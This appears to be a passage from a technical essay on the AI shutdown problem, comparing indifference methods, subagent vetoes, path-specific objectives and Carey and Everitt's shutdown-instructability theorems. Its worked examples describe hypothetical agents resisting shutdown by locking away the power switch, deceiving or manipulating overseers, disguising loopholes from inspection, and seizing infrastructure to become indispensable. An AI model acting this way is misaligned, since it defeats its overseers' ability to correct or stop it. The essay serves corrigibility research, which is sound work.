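Suppose the task is worth 10 units of utility, the overseer tries to press the button in half of all runs, and she cuts the power if the button doesn't respond, which leaves the task worth 0. Then E[U_N | do(B = 0)] is 5. The agent could give up 1 unit to lock the room that contains the power switch, or to convince her that all is well so that she never reaches for the button. Either action would raise the expected utility to 9, and the agent would give up as much as 5 units to take one of them.

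In ordinary runs the button works and nobody needs the power switch. But the agent can't tell in advance which runs are ordinary, so it locks the room or deceives the overseer in all of them. Deceiving her also prevents real presses. The agent therefore still has a reason to interfere with the overseer, even though the design removes its reason to interfere with the button.

Armstrong added that the reverse can happen when the mechanism presses a button that nobody wanted to press. For example, people might keep restarting an agent that had shut down for no apparent reason, which would give the agent a reason to stop them.

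Taylor considered telling people not to use force if the button failed, but called this brittle and unrealistic. In a later online discussion, someone suggested running the agent for only a few minutes or hours, with a willing overseer locked in a control room with the button. Nobody outside could see what the agent was doing. The agent would then have no resistance to prevent, but its overseers would also have no other way to stop it if the button actually broke.

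### Warnings that the agent ignores

An agent of this kind also ignores signs that the button will be pressed. An example comes from the comments on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, an earlier post in which Taylor formalised an idea of Olah's. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if the coin landed heads. A paperclip has value only if the button is pressed, and a staple only if it is not. Suppose that in those cases a paperclip is worth 3 and a staple 2.

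| Plan | Agent's own estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Always a paperclip | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent always makes a paperclip. It scores the best and worst plans equally, because once an intervention sets the button, the coin gives no information about the button's state.

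One participant in the discussion thought this was what the designers had asked for, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the agent is supposed to ignore effects that go through the button. The person who had raised the example replied that a good design would let the agent respond to news about a press without trying to influence the press. People might reach for the button several steps before they press it, or decide to press it because lightning has struck the agent. A sensible agent would notice such signs and begin a safe shutdown. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* ignores a hand moving towards its button and reacts only to the press itself.

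According to the same discussion, Taylor knew of a version that does respond to such signs, but it was not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent built that way would have an incentive to change its own design. Ignoring warnings seems the least serious of the three faults, since the agent still stops when the button is pressed, though it may do harm before then.

### The missing tie between the press and its reasons

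These faults all come from overriding the line of the model that contains the overseer's rule. The agent influences the button through that line, so overriding it removes the incentive to cause or prevent presses. But the line also connects the press to her reasons. Without it, the agent plans for a world in which her intentions and the button often disagree. It bets on that disagreement, prepares for her reaction to it, and learns nothing about the button from watching her. Taylor traced the bad bets and the resistance to this override, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid them.

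A more realistic q does not restore the connection. In the earlier proposal by Olah and Taylor, the weight on each case is the real chance of that case. A policy π scores an alternative policy π′ as

v_π(π′) = Σ_b P(B = b | π) · E[U | do(B = b), π′],

and π is acceptable if no alternative scores higher than π itself. The chance of a press comes from the policy that the agent actually follows, but the agent treats each press as an intervention when it compares alternatives.

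Taylor tried this on a game with ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. The overseer presses the button after the agent has made eight paperclips. If the button is never pressed, the agent earns 1 per paperclip. If it is pressed, the agent earns 1 for each step it spends shut down. The agent could earn 7 by making seven paperclips and then stopping.

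A reader worked out that the acceptable policy is to choose at random. With probability 5/9 the agent makes paperclips until a press comes, and with probability 4/9 it shuts down at once. The overall chance of a press is then 5/9, as the formula requires. The agent's estimate for making paperclips is 10 × 4/9 + 2 × 5/9 = 50/9, and its estimate for shutting down at once is 10 × 5/9, also 50/9. But making paperclips always leads to a press after the eighth, so it earns only 2, and shutting down at once never leads to a press, so it earns nothing. The agent expects about 5.6 but gets about 1.1 on average, because it uses the correct overall chance of a press but ignores that presses come only when it makes paperclips.

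Another option, which *Stop button towards a causal solution* discusses, is to intervene further upstream, on the overseer's wish to press.

### Two subagents that must agree

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) splits the weighted sum between two subagents within one AI. The task subagent maximises E[U_N | do(B = 0)], and the shutdown subagent maximises E[U_S | do(B = 1)], both given what the AI has observed so far. The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

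Each subagent plans as though the button is certain to end up in its favor, so it seems to lose nothing by promising the other full control in the opposite case. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the two to bet all their influence on the button, so that the task subagent takes over if the button isn't pressed and the shutdown subagent takes over if it is. Until then, each vetoes anything it likes less than the default.

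The veto is an advantage over maximising a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Suppose the default in the construction example is to do nothing, which is worth 0 to both subagents. The disobedient software is worth −100 to the shutdown subagent, so the shutdown subagent vetoes it, no matter how much the software would help with the task. An agent that maximised a weighted sum would write the software if it helped with the task enough.

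But if doing nothing already suits the shutdown subagent, it may veto everything else, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. One reader suggested adding an option to do nothing except give the shutdown subagent a small reward, which would make the plain default less attractive. Another thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. The veto might also block actions with immediate downsides and later benefits, because the shutdown subagent is sure that the AI will have stopped by then. Wentworth replied that this depends on how U_S values such actions, which need not resemble how U_N values them.

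Wentworth and Lorell wanted to give the task subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people could see what the AI does when it mostly pursues its task. A reader objected that any subagent with a veto can demand an equal share and threaten to block everything until it gets one. Others pointed out that each subagent would gain by destroying or escaping the other, a problem the proposal sets aside.

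Some critics argued that the subagents would still manipulate the button, but whether they would depends on whether they condition or intervene on its state. One critic imagined three equally likely cases. In the first the button is pressed, in the second it is not, and both cases are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third the AI controls the button, and the outcome is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If each subagent conditions on its preferred button state, both want the AI to leave the button unpressed in the third case, because this raises the task subagent's average from 0 to 3 and the shutdown subagent's from −3 to 0. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents intervene instead, so the third case counts in both averages whatever the AI does with the button. The averages are 2 and −2 either way, and neither subagent gains by controlling the button. The critic accepted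 this reply.

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) examines a similar arrangement without interventions. Nash bargaining, a standard rule for finding a compromise, picks the option with the highest product of the two parties' utilities. A.H. scales both utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the shutdown utility to 0 if the AI carries on after a button press. Carrying on then makes the product 0, so the AI shuts down.

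But the AI still has a reason to tamper with the button beforehand. Suppose the shutdown utility is 1 whenever the AI behaves correctly, and the task is worth 0.8 without a press and 0.3 with one. If the chance of a press is 0.5, the AI's expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If it can cut that chance to 0.1 by giving up 0.1 of task utility in either case, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main missing piece, since they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

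They also bring back the problem of bad bets. Taylor pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button is independent of the human pressing it, and could lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth did not think this ruled the proposal out, because he thought corrigible agents would probably be inefficient in some ways. He suggested correcting the AI's overall odds by adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs, whose only goal would be to make money from the other two. But he had no good argument about whether this subagent would give the AI a new reason to influence the button.

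Another reader worried that the task subagent could propose a successor that pursues U_N forever if no press comes in the first round, and U_S forever if one does. The task subagent is certain that no press will come in that round, and the other subagent is certain that one will, so both accept. If no press comes, the successor has no reason to respond to any later press. The basic version of the proposal avoids this problem because it has only one opportunity for a press. For longer runs, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a separate subagent for every time at which the first press could come. One reader doubted that this would extend to richer instructions, which might need so many subagents that one of them would always use its veto.

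Even with a single opportunity, neither subagent cares whether people can reach the button. Wentworth confirmed that the shutdown subagent would not veto the button's removal, because it expects a press anyway. Both subagents do want an accurate reading of the button, since they have bet everything on it. They might therefore be happy to put it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could hide it from them or press it.

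## Removing the incentive to influence the overseer

Intervening on the button is one way to stop an agent from trying to influence it. A more general approach is to identify which parts of the world the agent would benefit from influencing, then change its objective so that it does not benefit from influencing the overseer.

### What an agent would gain by influencing the button

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are structural causal models drawn as graphs. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. If the arrow points into a decision node, the agent can see the variable it comes from when making that decision.

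An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X would help it reach its goal. The exact definition uses a nested counterfactual, U_{X(d)}. This is the utility that results if the agent does what it actually does, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative d,

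E_π*[U_{X(d)} | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o],

where o is what the agent has observed. In other words, if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects, the choice would matter.

The agent from the second section that receives 2 for shutting down and 10 for its task gives up 1 unit of its task payoff to cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, and expects 8.3. If it manipulated the overseer but the button behaved as though it had done nothing, it would expect 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. These payoffs differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the button. If shutting down also gave it 10, the incentive would disappear, because its best policy would be to do nothing and receive 10 however often the overseer pressed.

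Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods remove this incentive. That is true of the conditional correction when presses are unrelated to how the task is going, but not in the coin and arm example. The agent that builds the arm expects 10. If it built the arm but the button behaved as though the agent had only watched the coin, the button would not be pressed and the agent would expect 5. The agent therefore has a control incentive over its own button. Carey and Everitt's diagram of utility indifference has no arrow from the agent's first decision to the press, which is correct for an agent that plans under do(B = 0) but not for one that conditions on B = 0.

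Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that depends only on the graph. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for at least one choice of the functions behind the arrows. The agent with a payoff of exactly 10 has such a chain in its diagram but no incentive. Without such a chain, no choice of functions can create the incentive, so a designer who removes every such chain does not have to balance payoffs.

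The agent also needs an incentive to respond to the shutdown button, since its second action should depend on whether the button was pressed. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, an intervention on the variable would sometimes change the decision. To test for this, one deletes the arrows that bring the agent no useful information and checks whether a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. A good design has a response incentive on the button at the second decision and no control incentive over it at the first.

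### Scoring an action as if it had no effect on the overseer

One way to remove the chain is to leave the world alone and change how the agent scores its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, for which it is hard to write a reward and which an agent could easily harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer picks a default action, ā. The agent then scores each action a by letting the ordinary part of the world respond to a, while the delicate part develops as it would have under ā. If the press is the delicate part, the score is

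E[U(a, B(ā))],

where B(ā) is the press that would come if the agent took the default action, and U is task utility without a press and shutdown utility with one.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so, while an agent scored as if the person stayed where they were takes the long way. When they made this second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. The agent doesn't try to change the delicate state, here the person's position, but it does respond to changes that have already happened. An agent with a shutdown button would therefore still stop after a real press.

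Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective. But causal indifference sets the button's state directly, while a default action leaves the press dependent on its ordinary causes. This matters a lot in the problem cases from the previous section. The table shows the agent's expected gain from each option, assuming that shutdown is worth 0 and that causal indifference gives both button states equal weight.

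| Option | Causal indifference | Press as under the default action |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket that pays if the button defies the overseer | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Prepare a recovery plan for failures after which she always presses | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Lock the room that contains the power switch | +2 | −0.5 |
| Match paperclips and staples to the coin, instead of always making paperclips | −0.25 | +1 |

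The agent with the default action chooses sensibly in every case. It expects the button to work and the overseer to press it for her usual reasons, so it has no use for the ticket, the recovery plan or the lock, and it can use the coin to predict whether she will press it.

The trouble returns when the agent's own behavior leads the overseer to press the button, which is when she most needs it. Suppose the default plan is worth 10 and never alarms her, while another plan is worth 20 and always does. If the agent follows the alarming plan, she will press the button, and if that has no effect she will cut the power, which leaves the task worth 0. She would not press the button under the default plan, so the agent scores the alarming plan as if she had not pressed it. It still expects her to cut the power unless it gives up 1 unit of value to lock the room. The alarming plan with a locked room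 scores 19, so the agent chooses it.

The score is also hard to measure. It combines what the ordinary world does after one action with what the overseer does after another, and no single run contains both. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond one time step, experiments cannot identify it without further assumptions. A designer can calculate the score in a simulator, or approximate it by forecasting how the delicate state usually develops or by holding that state at its present value. A poor approximation still removes the control incentive as long as the imputed value does not depend on the agent's action, though it may make the agent worse at everything else.

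### Where to cut

The agent's action affects what the overseer sees, then what she believes, then whether she wants to stop the agent, then whether she presses the button, and then whether the button registers the press. A designer can cut this chain at any link. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* cuts it at the button. *Stop button*, a post by tailcalled, cuts it at the overseer's wish to press the button.

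Let W = 1 if she wants to press and W = 0 if she does not. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(W = 0)] + E[R | do(W = 1)],

where R is a reward for the button going down and the agent stopping within, say, a minute. In the power-switch case, cutting at the button gave the agent a reason to lock the room, because it imagined an angry overseer with a dead button. Under do(W = 0) she has no wish to press, so the task is worth 10 and locking the room only reduces it to 9. Under do(W = 1) the agent earns R only if her wish leads to a press, so it also has a reason to keep the button working and within her reach. The earlier designs gave it none.

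But this works only if the intervention covers every wish she has to stop the agent, or the beliefs behind those wishes. If it removes her wish to press the button but not her belief that the agent is doing damage, she may cut the power instead, and the agent again gains by locking the room. In a footnote, Tailcalled suggests a counterfactual in which everybody trusts the AI, but observes that trust would be much harder to define than an attempt to press a button. The agent's world model must also contain a separate variable for whatever the designer wants to set, and must predict realistic behavior after that variable is changed.

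The post lists other drawbacks. The agent would watch people closely for signs that they wanted to press the button, and might press it for them in case they fell on the way. This would at least make it respond to warnings. But it would have no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI stops on request while its drones kill everyone, and it still scores highly on both terms. A richer shutdown utility than R could take the drones into account, but someone would have to specify it.

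Nate Soares raised a more basic objection in the comments. He imagined an agent that is preparing to kill everyone because U_N happens to require it. People see this and want to press the agent's button to stop it. The agent locks the doors to the button, reasoning that its objective concerns only wishes to press that were created by an outside intervention, and that these people want to press because of what they saw. Soares did not see how the agent could treat a wish to press as a reason to stop without also having a reason to cause or prevent the wish.

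Tailcalled replied that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so do(W = 1) includes the cases in which people want to press for ordinary reasons. Suppose the agent's conduct gives people such reasons in 20 runs out of 100. If it locks the doors in those runs, it loses R in all 20 under do(W = 1) and gains nothing under do(W = 0), because nobody then tries to get in. Leaving the doors open therefore scores higher. According to the reply, the agent would also not frighten people into pressing, because both terms fix what people want whatever the agent does.

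This is a good answer if the agent evaluates whole policies by that formula. Soares doubted that training would produce such an agent. Tailcalled proposed training the agent in a simulation where people's wishes never depend on its behavior. Soares argued that a capable agent would notice, once deployed, that people's wishes respond to what it does and that neither intervention is in force. Its training would then no longer determine how it behaves, and it might prevent shutdown while waiting for an intervention to resume. Tailcalled conceded that he had underestimated this problem, but pointed out that an agent that stops soon after people object has little time to go wrong.

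The agent also still takes bad bets when the designer intervenes on the overseer's wish to shut it down instead of on the button. Soares noticed that people could win money from the agent by betting that they would want to shut it down as soon as it acted frighteningly. In Tailcalled's example, someone offers the agent $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. The agent expects to win easily because it assumes that its conduct has no effect on anyone's wish to stop it. Wherever the designer cuts the causal chain between the agent's conduct and its shutdown, the agent misjudges how people will respond to it at that link. If the cut is earlier in the chain, the agent no longer imagines an overseer struggling with a button that doesn't work, but it is wrong about more of her mind.

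### Influence without an incentive

Even a perfect cut removes only the agent's reason to influence the overseer, and the agent may still influence her as a side effect of something else it does. Everitt and colleagues say that their definition of a control incentive does not count side effects. If a variable X has no effect on utility, there is no control incentive on X, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way.

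Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition to their account of delicate state. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens at once when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. One example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

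They tested this in a simulation of content recommendation with ten user types and ten article types. Small neural networks learned to recommend articles that users would click on. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in what they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst, which rewarded networks for making users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and scored the networks as if they had no effect on them. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would otherwise have developed. All three slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. The researchers had built this tendency into the simulation, so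 the result is weak evidence about real users, but it does show that a recommender can change people without any incentive to do so.

Carey and Everitt's manipulation case, from the third section, has the same structure, with an overseer in place of the users. She loses 4 each time she wants a shutdown but fails to request it. Suppose she wants the agent to carry on in half the runs, where this is worth 1 to her, and manipulation suppresses three eighths of the shutdown requests she would otherwise make. Her average is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3/8 × 4 = −0.25, which is less than the 0 she would get if the agent shut down. Suppose also that the agent's task is worth 10, and that manipulating her happens to raise this by 0.1, perhaps because the same messages sell more of some product.

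| | Leave her alone | Manipulate her |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 10 | 10.1 |
| Causal indifference, with equal weights | 5 | 5.05 |
| The overseer's average utility | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer, but neither does it to avoid shutdown. Manipulation adds 0.1 to task utility by a route that does not pass through the press, so cutting the link to the press does not remove the gain. If manipulation lowered task utility by 0.1 instead, neither agent would manipulate her. They give no weight to whether she can still judge them properly, so a tiny gain or loss in task utility determines whether they manipulate her.

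A designer who knew of this route could also block it, for instance by treating the overseer's mood as delicate, but would have to find every such route in advance. Carey and Everitt make the related complaint that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the overseer properly informed. An agent indifferent to her beliefs will not lie to her to keep running, but it will not correct her mistakes either.

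### Overseers who inspect the policy

The designs so far assume that the overseer reacts to what the agent does. She might instead read its code, test it before release or predict its behavior from its past record. Her decision then depends on the agent's policy, which includes what it would do in situations that never arise. An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot show this dependence, because it has a node for the agent's decision but none for the policy that produces it.

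*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines mechanised causal graphs, in which every ordinary variable V has an additional parent, Ṽ, called its mechanism. The mechanism determines how V depends on its other causes. For a decision D, the mechanism D̃ is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on D̃, so the prediction matches the choice even though the choice does not cause it. Similarly, when an overseer inspects the agent's policy, an arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism behind her button press without going through D.

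Suppose the overseer inspects the agent before release and presses the shutdown button if she finds that its policy relies on a loophole. The agent could follow an honest policy, exploit the loophole openly, or exploit it covertly. Shutdown is worth 0 to the agent.

| Policy | Task value | Chance that she presses | Score with only the arrow from action to press cut | Score with the arrow from policy to press also cut |
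|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Open loophole | 20 | 0.9 | 2 | **20** |
| Disguised loophole | 19 | 0.1 | **17.1** | 19 |

An agent that chooses between policies by the fourth column disguises the loophole, even though nothing it does after release can affect the press. If the second arrow is also cut, and the press is set to what it would be under the honest policy, the agent exploits the loophole openly, and she catches it in nine inspections out of ten. Cutting the second arrow therefore makes the agent easier to catch, but it also stops her inspections from deterring it. If she could detect at least half of the disguised loopholes, the agent in the fourth column would score the disguised policy at no more than 9.5 and choose the honest one, while the agent in the last column would exploit the loophole however good her inspections were.

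Whether the second arrow matters also depends on how the agent makes decisions. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish three decision theories by what they condition or intervene on:

- Evidential decision theory maximises E[U | D = d, o].
- Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(D = d), o].
- Functional decision theory maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

An agent that follows causal decision theory evaluates its decision separately from the rule that produced it, so it treats the inspection as settled when it acts and exploits the loophole. An evidential agent that does not yet know the result treats its own choice as evidence about what the overseer found. Once it knows that it has passed, its choice gives it no further evidence about the inspection, so it exploits the loophole too. A functional agent chooses a rule without conditioning on its observations, so it still gives weight to the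 runs in which that rule would have failed. MacDermott and colleagues show the same pattern in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where only the functional agent leaves the smaller prize behind after seeing that the larger one is there.

A further difficulty arises when the overseer tests a copy of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues consider two agents that run the same source code. Intervening on the policy could mean altering the compiled program on one machine, which leaves the copy's behaviour unchanged, or changing what the code does wherever it runs, which changes the copy's behaviour too. They call the first kind of causation physical and the second logical. In the logical model, an arrow leads from the agent's policy to the overseer's test results. In the physical model, the policy and the test results only share a cause. The designer must therefore decide what counts as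 changing a policy before the graph can show whether the agent has an incentive to influence the test.

### Rewarding deference and a working switch

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the agent for deferring to its overseer instead of making it indifferent to her. In his basic model the agent can act at once, which bypasses the off switch, or propose an action and wait for her to allow it or turn the agent off, or shut itself down. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

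- Deference is worth +1 if the agent waits for her reply, and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself down.
- Switch access is worth 0 if the agent leaves the switch as likely to work as it would have been had the agent done nothing, and less if the likelihood changes in either direction.
- Truthfulness is worth +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact penalises changes in how well the agent's surroundings would serve a range of other goals.
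- Task utility lies between −M and M.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, are meant to stop later parts from outweighing earlier ones. Acting at once instead of waiting lowers the deference part by 2α₁. The agent can gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Mα₅ in return from truthfulness, low impact and the task together, and Nayebi requires α₁ to be large enough to exceed this. He proves that with suitable weights every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch as it was. The agent waits whatever rule the overseer uses to reply, because it is rewarded for waiting, not for her answer.

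The switch-access term uses the interventional reading of "if". The switch counts as working if, in the agent's model, waiting followed by an "off" reply leads to shutdown. The designer sets that reply directly in the model, as do(B = 1) does, so the test does not depend on how often she actually turns the agent off. The term also compares the result of the agent's action with the result of one step of inaction, which is a counterfactual about the agent. It penalises any change to the switch, including an accidental one, so it covers side effects that the control-incentive test leaves out.

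Nayebi's proposal protects the switch better than it protects the overseer's judgement. One measure he suggests for the low-impact term is the highest chance of a shutdown within a few steps under any possible behavior of the surroundings. This measures whether the overseer could press the switch, not how likely she is to, although Nayebi says it penalises any change in that likelihood. An agent could talk her out of pressing with carefully selected true facts and leave the measure unchanged. In reply to a similar worry, Nayebi says that the low-impact term blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but this depends on whether the designer has chosen other goals that the harm would affect.

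Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the corrigibility conditions in his basic model and still leave people worse off on average. To show that his own design benefits them, he assumes that the overseer turns the agent off whenever continuing would be worse, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The first assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's manipulation case. The comparison with inaction also doesn't help when the overseer has already inspected the policy, because the beliefs she formed from the inspection are the same whether the agent now acts or does nothing, so they cancel out of the penalty.

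## Obedience required under every overseer policy

Each design so far gives the agent something to maximise. Carey and Everitt also propose a test of an agent's behaviour and the outcomes for the overseer, and they call an agent that passes "shutdown instructable". Applying the test doesn't require looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything.

The test has three conditions: the agent obeys, the overseer presses the button whenever she needs to, and shutting down does no harm. The first condition has two versions, and an agent that makes sure nobody ever asks it to stop can satisfy one but fail the other.

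### Two kinds of obedience

An agent is obedient on distribution if

P(B = 1 and the agent carries on) = 0,

which means that it never ignores a press that actually occurs. It is obedient under intervention if

P(shutdown | do(B = 1)) = 1,

which means that it shuts down in every run when something sets the button to "pressed".

Suppose a chatbot earns more the longer people talk to it. It changes the subject so well that no user ever presses its stop button (B = 1), but if one did, it would open a new window and carry on. The probability of a press is 0, so the probability of an ignored press is also 0. The chatbot is therefore obedient on distribution, even though it never shuts down under do(B = 1).

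The second condition implies the first. If all 100 runs end in shutdown when something forces a press, they include the runs in which the overseer would have pressed anyway, and in those runs the intervention changes nothing. A tester can check the second condition by sending requests at times unrelated to how the task is going. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues did something similar with thirteen language models by announcing, partway through a list of math problems, that the next command would switch the model off.

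"Shutdown" here covers the agent and any subagents. In the construction example, an agent that stops but leaves its machinery running is therefore disobedient.

### Vigilance and caution

Obedience is of little use to an overseer who doesn't press the button when she should. Let V be her own utility, with 0 for a neutral outcome, and let V_off be what V would be if the agent shut down. Let i be everything she knows when she decides whether to press. She is vigilant if

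E[V | i] < E[V_off | i] implies B = 1.

An agent ensures vigilance if this holds with probability 1. The expectations depend on the agent's actual policy, including its later actions, not on what she believes about that policy.

An obedient agent with a vigilant overseer can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If stopping it would do more harm than letting it continue, she has no reason to press. Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, caution:

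E[V_off] ≥ 0.

Suppose that letting the agent carry on is worth 10 to the overseer in half of all runs and −30 in the other half. She can see which kind of run she is in, and stopping is worth 0. If she presses in the bad runs and the agent obeys, she averages 5. An agent that breaks any one of the conditions can bring this down to −10:

| What the agent does | Condition it breaks | Her average |
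|---|---|---|
| Ignores her presses | Obedience | −10 |
| Talks her out of pressing in the bad runs | Vigilance | −10 |
| Takes over the power grid, so that stopping it is worth −40 | Caution | −10 |

The agent in the last row would obey a press, and the overseer is right not to press, because −30 is better than −40. Carey and Everitt's manipulation case from earlier sections belongs in the second row.

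If the overseer couldn't tell good runs from bad ones, letting a run continue would be worth −10 on average. She would have to press the button every time to count as vigilant, and would average 0 instead of 5. Better information lets a vigilant overseer press it less often.

Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The claim about withheld information seems too strong. Suppose a bad run costs the overseer only 4 instead of 30, and the agent hides which runs are bad. Letting the agent continue is then worth 3 on average, so she counts as vigilant even if she never presses. The agent would obey a press, and stopping it does no harm, so it meets all three conditions. But she averages 3, and would have averaged 5 if the agent had shown her which runs were bad.

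They acknowledge that the definition permits other kinds of manipulation if the agent makes up for them. For example, the agent might manipulate the overseer into giving it more computing power but also cure cancer.

### Why the three conditions are enough

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the overseer with a negative expected outcome (Proposition 6). The proof divides the things she might know into two groups. In the first group, letting the agent carry on is worse than stopping it. Vigilance means that she presses, and obedience means that the agent shuts down, so she gets V_off. In the second group, carrying on is at least as good as V_off by definition. Adding up both groups gives

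E[V] = Σ_i P(i) · E[V | i] ≥ Σ_i P(i) · E[V_off | i] = E[V_off] ≥ 0.

The first inequality uses obedience and vigilance, and the last uses caution. The step in between works because what she knows when she decides cannot depend on whether the agent later shuts down. (Strictly, E[V | i] already takes account of her press and the agent's response, so the first group turns out to be empty if she is vigilant and the agent obeys.)

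This proof uses obedience only when the overseer actually presses the button, so obedience on distribution would be enough. If the chatbot's users never have a reason to stop it, they are not harmed by the fact that it would have ignored them. The stricter condition, obedience under every overseer policy, matters when the overseer might have been different.

### Replacing the overseer

A simple way to check whether somebody really controls an agent is to ask what would happen if they changed their mind. In 2020, Alex Turner named the property being tested "non-obstruction" and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

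Carey and Everitt turned these suggestions into a theorem. They start with a list of changes to the overseer. Each change gives her a new utility function and a new rule for pressing the button, while the agent's policy stays the same. For example, a user who dislikes a chatbot might come to like it, and so stop asking it to shut down. The agent is non-obstructive if, after every change on the list,

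E[V] ≥ E[V_off].

This is the third reading of "if the overseer presses", with her goals varying as well as her rule.

The list can't include every possible change, because one such change would make the overseer hate everything the agent does but never press the button. Only an agent that always shut down would be non-obstructive for her. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that she remains vigilant in every run in which she was vigilant before the change.

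An agent obeys under intervention and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance (Theorem 14). This result partly confirms Dennis's conjecture.

The theorem does not include caution. The agent that took over the power grid leaves the overseer with −10, and stopping it would leave her with −40, so the agent does not count as obstructing her. It would count if the comparison were with never having switched the agent on, as in the informal version of the idea.

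### One intervention covers every rule

Half of the theorem says that an obedient agent with a vigilant overseer is non-obstructive, and the proof of this half connects the second reading of "if" to the third. Give the overseer any new goal and any new rule, and write P_new for probabilities after the change. Then

P_new(shutdown | do(B = 1)) = P(shutdown | do(B = 1)) = 1.

The new goal can't affect whether the shutdown happens, because her utility comes after the shutdown in the causal order. The new rule makes no difference either, because do(B = 1) replaces the line of the model that contains her rule, whatever that rule is, with "pressed". (The paper prints the last value as 0, which must be a slip.) Obedience therefore still holds after every change, and vigilance holds by assumption. The argument for Proposition 6, without its final step, then gives E[V] ≥ E[V_off] for the new overseer.

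Deleting the same line caused a problem in causal indifference because the agent planned for a world in which the overseer had no effect on the button. Here, the intervention is part of the test, not the agent's objective, so the agent has no reason to plan for it.

The same reasoning shows that obedience under intervention is equivalent to obedience on distribution under every rule the overseer might follow. An agent that stops after every forced press will also stop after any press that a rule produces, because the rule affects the agent only through the press. If the agent sometimes ignores a forced press, it does so in at least one state of the overseer's knowledge, and it will sometimes disobey an overseer who presses in that state. For example, a tester who uses do(B = 1) can catch the agent that ignored its button in the failing task without having to think of an overseer who presses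 after successes.

This shortcut works only if the agent can't learn the overseer's rule except through the button. Suppose an agent has read the overseer's instructions and behaves differently with strict overseers than with lenient ones. A new rule can then affect the agent's behavior other than through the button, and a tester would have to repeat the intervention for each kind of overseer.

The other half of the theorem is that an agent that is disobedient, or fails to ensure vigilance, obstructs some overseer. If the agent sometimes ignores a forced press, the proof uses a rule that makes the overseer press in a situation where this happens, and a goal under which she loses α for every ignored press. Stopping the agent never involves ignoring a press, so V_off does not depend on α, but a large enough α makes E[V] lower than E[V_off]. For example, if the agent ignores her in one run out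 of 1,000, she gets at most 10 in the others, and stopping it is worth 0, then α = 10,000 is enough. If she sometimes fails to press when she should, a similar goal makes the loss from carrying on in those cases as large as the proof requires.

### A chatbot that inverts its instructions

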